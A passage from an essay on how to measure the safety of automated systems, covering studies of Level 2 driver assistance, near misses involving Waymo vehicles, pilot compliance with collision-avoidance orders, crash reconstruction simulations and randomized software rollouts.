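Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise and Autopilot are the largest trial of having people supervise a machine, with millions of drivers now doing so. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. Some of the simpler features sold with it do prevent crashes. According to Waymo's summary of the research, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one in front.

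Like the F-16's recovery system, emergency braking acts briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged, whereas partial automation changes that job from driving to monitoring. Crashes that happen because drivers stop watching may offset any that partial automation prevents by keeping the car in its lane.

These studies cannot rule out a modest benefit. Insurers usually know whether a car has a system but not whether the driver had switched it on, so the miles driven by hand would dilute any real effect. People who pay for such features may also drive differently from those who don't. Carmakers have records that could answer the question, but they would have to release crash data along with the miles driven with the system on and off, by type of road. Without those records, it is fair to conclude that there is no clear benefit and that nobody should buy partial automation as a safety feature.

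### Measures that give earlier answers

Near misses are more common than accidents, and they can reveal quickly that a fix has failed. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because of the construction-zone problem and began restoring them in late July. Just over three months later, the Burlingame incidents on 5 November showed California's regulator that the fix had failed, without anyone being hurt. But the number of near misses counted depends on who records them. Austin's school district reported repeated cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, and a city whose schools did not track this would seem safer. Some near misses also do not predict serious harm, as the argument over the Washington Metro's station overruns showed.

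Compliance is easier to measure because no accident has to happen first. But the result can depend on the scoring method. By one method, pilots followed 38 per cent of collision avoidance orders after eight seconds, and by another, 55 per cent. Compliance is also only as useful as the orders themselves, since a crew that always obeyed a faulty machine would score perfectly.

Simulation can test situations too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that does not speed or drink will seldom repeat what those drivers did. Reconstructions of human crashes also contain none of the mistakes that only software makes,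 such as driving into a closed lane as if it were open. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS similarly omitted the alarms that accompany a real sensor failure.

Introducing a change in stages limits the damage if it goes wrong and leaves an unchanged group for comparison. The Metro automated one line before the others, and Waymo adds cities one at a time. But organisations tend to begin where conditions are easiest, so good results in the first stage may not predict results in the next.

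A company that updates cars over the air could avoid this by choosing at random which half of its fleet gets new software first. Both halves would face the same weather, traffic and roads. But if an update cut Waymo's injury crashes by 30 per cent, each half would have to drive about 220 million miles to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The company would have to measure more common events instead, such as hard braking, and assume that they rise and fall with injuries. It would also have to justify leaving half its cars on the old software if it already believed that the new version would save lives.
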